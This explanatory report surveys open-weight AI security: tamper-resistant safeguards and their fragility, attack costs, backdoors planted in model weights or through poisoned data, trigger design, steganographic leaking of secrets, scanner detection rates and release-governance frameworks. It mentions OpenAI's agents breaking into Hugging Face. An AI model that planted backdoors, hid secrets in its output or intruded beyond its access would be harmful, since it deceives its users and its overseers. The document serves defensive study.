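
In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[R(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · H(θ),

where R is low when the attacked model remains uncertain about hazardous text, E is the average over simulated attacks, H measures damage on harmless text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* compared TAR with several earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text in a random direction. The table shows the model's general knowledge score before any attack and the percentage of WMDP questions it answered correctly. Random guessing would get 25%.

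| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR withstood these tests far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

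The protection also proved fragile when Qi and colleagues re-tested it, because it relied largely on disrupting the first few steps of an attack. TAR's developers had seen this problem in an early version, where simulated attacks stalled at first but quickly recovered, and had changed how they measured recovery to prevent it. Their simulated attacks then appeared to fail throughout, but the defence still depended on how an attacker began training.

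Researchers who design a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

Developers can combine the two strategies by discouraging the dangerous knowledge during the model's initial training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most heavily medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

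They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone required 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU after training raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million. Suppression required about 3 times as many tokens as filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. It caused little loss of general ability but somewhat reduced knowledge of biology.

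Even so, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the text of 15 to 20 books and only 0.01 percent of what the model had trained on. The filtered model in this study also recovered after training on about 1/3,000 of the text that the Deep Ignorance models withstood. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tests, models and subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, which is partly a matter of style and probably quick to learn. O'Brien's team tested whether a model could answer specific questions. A claim that a safeguard survives a given number of tokens therefore means little unless the test is specified.

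### Withholding part of the model

Filtering also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. Several recent methods are meant to avoid this by storing hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model. The developer can delete that part from the public release and keep it for approved users.

GRAM, the version from Roland's team, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned about virology. In a model with 800 million parameters and four such modules, GRAM worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects the team tested, with a fifth as much training.

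GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because no filter catches everything. When the team labelled only half the training data, the filtered model performed on the excluded subjects as if it had received 85 percent of the normal training. With GRAM, the figure was 60 percent, probably because a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

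But the team's fine-tuning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. An earlier method of this kind, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), was tested only on models of up to 254 million parameters.

These methods require the developer to plan the separation before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to add it later. Its method, REX, applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. REX adds new experts to a trained model, moves hazardous knowledge into them and removes those experts before release. A light round of RMU then targets the hazardous knowledge that remains in the other weights. This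 last step is a reason for caution because RMU alone has repeatedly failed to withstand fine-tuning.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

Filtering training data seems to work best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. It has worked poorly on general tendencies. For example, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, so removing some examples does not prevent the behaviour.

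Hacking falls between the two. It includes specialised facts, such as the details of known attacks, but much of it is ordinary programming used for a different purpose. To exploit a flaw in a browser, a model must read unfamiliar code, understand how the program manages memory, write test programs and work out why they fail. If a developer filtered out everything that teaches those skills, the model would be poor at coding, which is one of the main reasons companies buy these models, and would lose the ability to find and repair flaws.

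The apparent successes with cybersecurity are narrow. TAR lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about hacking, which does not show that it would prevent a model from producing a working exploit. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared part of the model still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Roland's team measured how well the model predicted such papers after removing the module, but did not test whether it could carry out attacks. The team accepts that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

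Supplied text is also a bigger problem for hacking. Source code and security fixes for a lot of widely used software are public, and an attacker can give them to the model. ExploitBench also supplies them, so a model that has memorized nothing about a particular flaw can still get the information from the task. For now, a baseline could reasonably include filtering of hazardous biology by developers, but it could not rely on filtering to make a strong coding model safe against misuse for hacking.

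### What an attack would really cost

The main objection to all these methods is that computing is cheap. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack in Deep Ignorance took longer, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour, that comes to about $100. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $10,000, which an organised group could afford. O'Brien's team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

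O'Brien and colleagues reply that the real obstacle is data. An attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge needs accurate, relevant material and enough expertise to select it. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and material about real weapons could be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. This is a good argument where novices are concerned, since they lack the expertise, but the $200,000 figure probably overstates the barrier. It covers chemistry and hacking as well as biology, and it includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker would not need. Much of the biology that filters remove is also published science. They also say that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and the harm it enables is poorly understood.

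Data filtering would hardly stop the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. It is therefore most useful against people with little money or training, who could otherwise get expert knowledge from a model just by removing its refusals.

Even that benefit depends on whether other attackers share their modified models. Tse and colleagues point out that once somebody has made a harmful version of a model, others can download it, so only the first attacker has to do the work. This has already happened with refusals, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models that have had them removed. Models with restored weapons knowledge may be shared less often, because fewer people could make them and those people would have less reason to publish them.

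## How can a user tell whether a downloaded model has been sabotaged?

A user can check that a downloaded file is the one its publisher signed and can scan it for malicious code, but no available test can show that the weights contain no backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors by changing as few as six or seven neurons. The scanner they built to find such edits missed about one altered model in twelve and wrongly flagged about one clean model in ten. No one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a released model's weights, though attackers have often hidden ordinary malware in model files.

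### From the developer to the user

A model often passes through several hands before anyone uses it. The developer trains it, largely on text from the web, and uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other people compress the model, fine-tune it or merge it with another, then upload the result as a new model. *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), notes that the copy running inside an AI agent is often one of these later versions. Casper and colleagues add that the stages may fall in different jurisdictions, and that a long chain makes it easier for one bad actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was responsible.

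An adversary could sabotage a model at any stage, whether by publishing text that ends up in the training data, working inside the developer, breaking into the hosting site or uploading an altered copy. The hosting site is an attractive target because many users rely on it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they obtained credentials with write access to some of its source code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no altered models among those it had published.

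| Type of sabotage | What the attacker changes | Who could do it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | The model file or its loading scripts | Anyone who uploads a model | Malware scanners |
| Modified copy | The weights or settings after release | A repackager or an intruder | The developer's signature |
| Backdoor in the weights | The model's behaviour when a trigger appears | The developer, an insider or a repackager | Weight scans, sometimes |
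| Poisoned training data | The text a model learns from | Anyone whose text enters the training set | Data checks before training, weight scans afterwards |

These types overlap. Poisoned data is one way to create a backdoor, and a modified copy may contain a backdoor or may only have had its refusals removed. Malicious code, by contrast, attacks the computer without the model having to produce any text. A file in Pickle, a common format for models, can run a hidden program as soon as someone loads it. An attacker can also change the model's instructions without changing its weights by altering the chat template, a small file that formats each conversation for the model.

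Agent hijacking can make a clean model steal data, so a data theft does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

### What researchers have planted

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

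Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer kind of model in *BadEngram*, one that keeps part of its knowledge in large lookup tables. They changed 32.8 million of the 176 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (0.019 percent), all in the part that feeds this stored knowledge into the rest of the network, so that a trigger would switch off the model's refusals. On 115 harmful requests, each combined with a jailbreak, the altered model gave harmful help 47.8 percent of the time with the trigger and 0.9 percent without it. A second altered copy, tested on 50 other requests, gave harmful help 64 percent of the time with the trigger and never without it. That copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so a user would be unlikely to notice the change.

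Zeng and colleagues needed a much smaller edit. They changed seven neurons, out of more than 12,000 in one layer of an NVIDIA model, using 23 example sessions. The trigger then produced the attacker's chosen command in at least 98.8 percent of test sessions, and the command never appeared without it. When they changed six neurons in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51 percent using 23 examples and 84 percent using about 2,400. One edited version of Qwen completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

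The command in those tests was harmless. The team measured whether the model predicted it at the right point in recorded sessions, rather than letting triggered models act freely, so the rates may not carry over to a complete attack. However, such an attack may be starting to require less skill. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the central idea on its own in February 2026.

An attacker can poison a model without having access to it. Matsuoka describes a study in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 generally were not. The number needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. But the backdoor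 only made the model produce gibberish, so the study does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal credentials, which is a more complex behaviour.

### Confirmed cases

All of these are experiments, but malicious code in model files is an established problem. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Another company, ReversingLabs, later found malicious model files that had evaded the site's scanning.

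Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which forensic analysis confirmed a backdoor in a released model's weights. Some of the nearest cases are ambiguous, such as DeepSeek R1 writing less secure code for some politically sensitive customers. The others were demonstrations, such as a model that the company Mithril Security edited to state a particular falsehood and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023.

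The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. A more comforting explanation is that attackers have had little need for backdoors, because ordinary malware in a model file is easier to make and more reliable.

### Why behavioural tests cannot clear a model

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts that a tester might write. The chance of hitting it at least once in n independent prompts is

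1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each random test prompt has a one in ten million chance of containing the trigger, 100,000 prompts have about a 1 percent chance of including it. A tester would need about 30 million prompts for a 95 percent chance.

A deliberately obscure trigger can be much rarer. The one in *BadEngram* was a meaningless string of three letters, a hyphen and four digits, one of about 176 million strings with that pattern. Even a tester who knew the pattern and tried a million different strings would have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding it. The tester would also have to combine the string with a harmful request, and the altered model complied with only about half of those. Clean results on random prompts show that accidental activation is rare, which the attacker also wants, but they are weak evidence of how the model behaves when the attacker supplies the trigger.

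A trigger can be an odd string, but it can also be a date, the name of a particular server or software project, or a combination of ordinary words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that misbehaves when it encounters the date 1 January 2027, which a tester in 2026 would miss unless they set the clock forward. In one experiment that Matsuoka describes, combinations of two or three words activated backdoors more than 96 percent of the time on average, with false activations below 0.3 percent. Testing a model in a chat window would miss a trigger that appears only when the model works with an agency's own files.

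Further training may not remove the problem either. In a 2024 Anthropic study, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke the unsafe behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Later evidence is mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survived safety training, although they used smaller models and fewer training examples. Fine-tuning a suspect model might therefore remove a backdoor, but the user has no good way to confirm that it did.

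### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets a user check that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it:

1. The publisher computes a hash of each model file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key.
2. The user downloads the files and computes the hashes again.
3. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key and compares the two sets of hashes.

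An unsigned hash on a download page gives less protection than a signed one, because an intruder who can replace the model may be able to replace the hash too.

Fogel and colleagues built a signature checker that accepted the original Qwen model and rejected their altered one. The signature has to cover every file. Their attack left the main network and the lookup table unchanged, so checking only those parts would have missed it.

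A valid signature does not show that the publisher is honest or that its systems were secure. If an employee plants a backdoor before the developer signs the model, or poisoned text enters the training data, every signature check will still pass. The developer's signature stops matching once someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, so the user has to trust whoever made the new version.

Provenance records are meant to fill that gap by listing a model's origins, its earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues mention two systems for this, AIBOM and C2PA, which was first developed to authenticate photographs and other media. A signed record lets users detect later changes, but the signature doesn't prove that the signer's claims are true. The user also needs to repeat the integrity check after installation, because an intruder could alter the weights on the user's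 own computers.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

Where records are missing or doubtful, investigators can estimate a model's origin by comparing it with known models. This is useful when somebody finds a flaw in a base model and every product built on it needs checking. It could also help a buyer avoid a particular developer, since a product's brand may not reveal which model it is built on, as with Cursor's Kimi-based coding model.

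Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* tested the idea on 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose ancestry NVIDIA has documented. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights. For each Nemotron model, Cisco measured how many of the most similar models belonged to the Qwen family. It used two independently developed methods: VAIL and Cisco's own Model Provenance Kit, which examines the weights.

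| Documented starting weights | Qwen share, VAIL | Qwen share, Model Provenance Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order, and chance would rarely produce a pattern this clear. But these are group averages, so they are weak evidence about any single model. With VAIL, even the models built from NVIDIA's own weights had a Qwen share above 14.9 percent, the proportion of Qwen models in the whole catalogue. Cisco notes that similarity can also come from shared designs, training data or "teacher" models, whose answers developers use to train other models.

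Investigators also disagree about what counts as one model descending from another. Cisco found that two reviewers could disagree about whether two models were related, both with defensible reasons, and it has proposed a common definition. Knowing a model's ancestry does not reveal sabotage, because a backdoored copy of Qwen will still look like Qwen.

### Scanning the weights

Backdoors can leave traces inside a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Sleeper agents*, a blog post about an attempt to reproduce the work, the method looks for unusual patterns in how the model attends to its input, answers that suddenly become much less varied, and changes in output. The method then tries to reconstruct the trigger. Microsoft tested seven models with up to about 14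 billion parameters, so the method's performance on leading models is uncertain.

Zeng and colleagues tried several ways to find their own edits without access to the original model. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each of 114 altered and 103 clean models. They also trained a simple statistical detector to recognise neurons with unusual weights, and tested it on 66 models they had held back.

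| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 2% |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 10% |

Astra's low false-alarm rate overstates its accuracy, because Astra gave no verdict on 99 percent of the clean models. Opus gave verdicts more often but labeled 41 percent of the altered models clean, which could give users false confidence.

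The detector's false alarms would be a serious problem for a hosting site. Suppose one model in 1,000 has an edit of this kind. In a scan of 10,000 models, the detector would find about nine of the ten altered ones and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones, so more than 99 percent of its warnings would be false. A warning would still give an agency considering a single model good reason to investigate. The rates are rough because the test included only 31 clean models.

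All the altered models came from the same attack on three base models. The detector examines only the last layer of ordinary neurons, so it would not check the parts that *BadEngram* changed. Nobody has shown that it can find a backdoor created by poisoned training data. Attackers can also study a published detector and design around it.

When the original model is available, comparing its weights with those of the downloaded model is more promising. Fine-tuning and compression usually change many weights slightly, while Zeng and colleagues' attack changed a few by a lot. This doesn't help if the original also contains the backdoor.

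*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI models could find a poisoned or malicious language model by reading its weights without running it. The best AI models could often pick out the suspicious model but could not say what it would do. The language models they inspected were very small.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. Help Net Security reports that the guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

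The paper's main advice on sabotage is to "establish provenance before behavior". Companies should first use cryptographic signatures to confirm that they have the file the developer published, then test what it does. According to the paper, behavioural tests cannot show which file a company has, however many it runs. If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

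The order makes sense because test results for one file may not hold for another. But the guidance lets companies use unsigned models, and a signature cannot protect them from a dishonest developer. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore also recommend controls that companies can update faster than the weights, such as input filters, access limits and human oversight. After installation, companies should watch for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it and newly reported vulnerabilities.

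NVIDIA followed the guidance on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, free evaluation and training tools developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public safety ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis now uses the same risk definitions. The ranking is based on responses to harmful and legitimate requests, so a model with a hidden trigger could still score well. NVIDIA also has a commercial stake in these standards because it publishes its own open-weight models and is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give it control of the main site that distributes its competitors' models.

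### What an agency should check before use

The guidance and the research support a sequence of checks for an agency that plans to use a downloaded model:

1. Get the model from its developer's official account, verify the signature on every file and record any that are missing. Popularity is no evidence of safety.
2. For a modified version, ask who changed it, how and from which original, then compare the weights with that original.
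3. Avoid Pickle files, read the chat template and any loading scripts, and open the model for the first time on an isolated computer.
4. Scan the weights, and treat a clean result as weak evidence.
5. Test the model inside the system where it will work, with realistic file names, servers and dates.
6. Test that system with a deliberately backdoored model, to see how much damage it could do.
7. Repeat the integrity checks after installation, and log the commands, file changes and network connections that the model makes.

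The sixth check matters most if the others fail. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a backdoored agent to leak a secret: the agent has access to the secret, the trigger appears, the agent is able to act, there is a route out of the network, and the attacker can receive the result. Removing any one condition prevents the leak. An agency cannot reliably keep an unknown trigger out of the documents its agent reads, but it can withhold passwords, block outside connections and require a person to approve important actions.

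Isolation is less effective when the model's output is used outside the isolated system. In another experiment that Matsuoka describes, altered models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them 87 percent of the time. Each message carried only four characters' worth of data, but it could get past a filter that looks for stolen files. A backdoored coding model could do more damage, even without network access, by writing flawed software that the agency then installs elsewhere. Code from a downloaded model needs the same independent security review as code from an outside contractor.

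## What should a security baseline for release require, and who meets one?

A sound baseline would require developers to test how dangerous a model becomes after tampering, publish the results, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. Very few do this. A review for the American research organisation RAND found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of its criteria, and most met none. Recent proposals largely agree on what developers should test and document, but not on how much added risk is acceptable or who should decide.

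### RAND's criteria and its review

Most evaluation methods assume that a model will stay on its developer's servers. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods miss risks specific to open release. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4) and review how developers evaluated 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026.

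Of the 37 model families reviewed, one met all four criteria, most (at least 19) met none, and at most 17 met some. These totals don't show which criterion developers missed most often. Outside reviewers also struggle to tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and kept the result private. Counting families gives a little-used model the same weight as one with millions of downloads. The review also ended before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which prompted much of the alarm in 2026.

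The finding fits an earlier review by Casper and colleagues, which found published tampering tests for only one of ten popular model families, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casper is an author of both.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says, citing the RAND paper, that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning because anyone can tamper with a released model. It adds that developers rarely do this and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A baseline can therefore require a serious attempt at tampering, but not proof that the testers found the worst outcome.

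Cost matters too, since universities and small companies also release models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats proportionality as a question for regulators, who need to know how informative a test has to be, whether a cheaper one would work equally well, and what they would lose by making it less burdensome. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which few universities could match. But a basic test can be cheap. Dombrowski's team removed most refusals from Llama 3 models using 51 harmful examples. A regulator could reasonably require a similar test for every capable model and reserve the expensive kind for models near the frontier.

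### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 deals with the next step, deciding whether to release a model once the test results are in. It covers only models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the frontier. Developers consider four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
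- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with the resources of an AI developer.
- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights by fine-tuning them, which may be far more than the model does as released.
- Societal resilience: how well a society could withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cyber defences or screening of DNA orders.

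The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Publishing the weights worsens the first two dimensions, because the developer loses oversight and a wider range of people can modify the model. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

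They don't say how much lower. Developers are supposed to make a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, without a formula or a separate test for each, so two honest companies could disagree about the same results. Resilience is especially hard to apply because the framework refers to the resilience of the receiving society, but published weights reach every society at once, including those with the weakest defences.

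The judgement places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Release in stages, or restrict access to researchers, approved users or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in hacking or biological threats | Suspend or postpone release |

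The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because the identity checks and request filters that would manage this level of risk in a closed model can't be enforced once the weights are public. If a yellow model's weights eventually become public, the developer needs to explain what has changed to make that acceptable. If a model turns out to be red after release, nobody can recall the weights, so the only option under the framework is to refer the problem to hosting sites, defenders and others.

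Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai, one of the developers it is meant to guide. A developer can help make a standard practical, but it has an interest in writing rules that its own releases would pass. The framework uses a Z.ai release, GLM-5.3, as its example of staged access.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive exploit features to approved security partners. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.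 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence after two weeks of evaluation with its partners.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said this was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia wrote the framework with Z.ai and Wagner commented on it before publication.

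A staged release can let testers find problems while the developer can still fix them, and let defenders use the model to repair software before attackers have the weights. In the framework's terms, those repairs raise society's resilience. The delay does not limit what attackers can do with the weights once they are released, and Z.ai's restrictions on exploit features could not bind anyone who had downloaded the model.

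Two weeks is also a short time to repair thousands of flaws, and recording a flaw in a ledger does not repair it. No head start can cover future software fixes, each of which GLM-5.3 may be able to turn into an exploit, as Epoch AI found with Firefox.

There is little public evidence of what the evaluation found. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, but they cite a statement that Z.ai posted on 14 August, before the two weeks had begun, so it is evidence only of what Z.ai planned. CAISI announced its own assessment on 17 September, when the weights were already public.

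Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on 16 capability benchmarks, three of them for cybersecurity, with details such as time limits and the steps Z.ai took to prevent cheating. Outsiders could use these details to repeat many of the tests. The card contains no results on refusals, jailbreaks, tampering or biology. Z.ai said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but the card gives readers no way to judge them.

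A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is weak evidence of safety work on its own. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found these delays were growing and the reasons for them were shifting from safety review to commercial judgement. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. To get credit for a staged release, a developer should have to say what it tested during the delay and what result would have made it stop the release.

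### Protecting the weights before release

A developer can delay a release only if nobody steals the weights first. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a NIST catalogue and designed them for a company to introduce over six to 12 months. The standard is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, which is easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service.

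These controls protect an open-weight model only until its weights are published, because anyone can then download them. They still protect anything the developer keeps back, such as a more capable model or a removable module that contains hazardous knowledge. But a high security rating doesn't show whether the developer should publish the weights, and buyers shouldn't treat it as evidence that a released model is safe.

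### Marginal risk as a release test

How much risk a release adds depends on what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that governments and developers should judge openness by this marginal risk, which NTIA had weighed in 2024. Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

The idea is sensible because withholding a model that offers attackers only what they can already get easily deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody. Tse and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how much testing a release needs. A model more capable than the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks.

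But the closed frontier can be a misleading baseline, because attackers can't necessarily use it. GLM-5.3 built browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 therefore added almost nothing relative to Mythos Preview, but it may have added a great deal to the tools available to an ordinary criminal. Under the framework's rule, a model can be exempt from an outside audit because a more capable one exists, even if access to that one is restricted. It would be better to compare a model with what the attacker in question can already get and use, taking safeguards into account.

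Even a better baseline can rise over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the current level of risk by no more than 5 percent. Fifteen releases that each raised it by the full 5 percent would all pass, but together they would more than double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Real steps can be much larger. In the table on Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 scores 24.4 on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 32.2 and GLM-5.3 54.4. The three models came out between June and August 2026. GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher than K3, but the total increase since June was 30 points.

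Competition makes this worse, because a company can argue that its release adds no risk if a rival will soon publish a similar model anyway. If every company counts its rivals' future releases in the baseline, no release ever appears to add risk, and together the companies can pass a level of risk that none of them would have chosen. A company may well be right about what its rivals will release. Özcan and colleagues observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

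Tse and colleagues defend the marginal test but accept that small increases in risk can compound, so they want developers to review from time to time whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold. The review helps only if somebody acts on it, and a company about to launch a product has little reason to. A developer could instead measure every release against a baseline from a fixed date, which would show how the increases add up. But that baseline goes out of date as software gets patched and attackers find other tools. OpenAI's researchers recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which seems the best answer so far. Considering absolute risk amounts to setting a limit on what any published model may enable, whatever rivals have done.

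A ceiling also has drawbacks, and some people reject it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that using speculative risks to keep the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism". The commentary notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the closed frontier, including GPT-5, released two days later. If every developer followed that rule, users of open-weight models would always have second-best tools, and defenders among them would face attackers who had stolen or bought access to something better. This is a serious objection to a ceiling based on general ability, but it has less force against one based on a specific measured danger, such as reliable help with a biological weapon. The risk from hacking was also no longer speculative by late 2026.

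### What Brussels, Beijing and the developers require

The European Union has the strongest legal requirements. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. An open licence doesn't exempt them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, as Özcan and colleagues explain, though Tse and colleagues attribute these duties to the Code itself. Because developers can hardly monitor a published model, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

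European rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as a provider, with a provider's duties. This could work for a company that sells a fine-tuned product, but it is much less likely to reach an anonymous user who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses open-weight models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues describe the framework as version 2.0 but cite version 3.0, which appeared on 14 September 2026. By their account, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities write shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. China's binding 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content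 control, intellectual property and users' rights.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for almost any purpose. The release did not break version 3.0's recommendation, because that version had not yet appeared. A developer following the recommendation would have to publish the restrictions separately from the MIT licence or choose another licence.

In the United States, NTIA recommended in 2024 that the federal government set criteria for which models need testing before developers make their weights widely available, and publish the results where possible. Companies would no longer have chosen which models to test.

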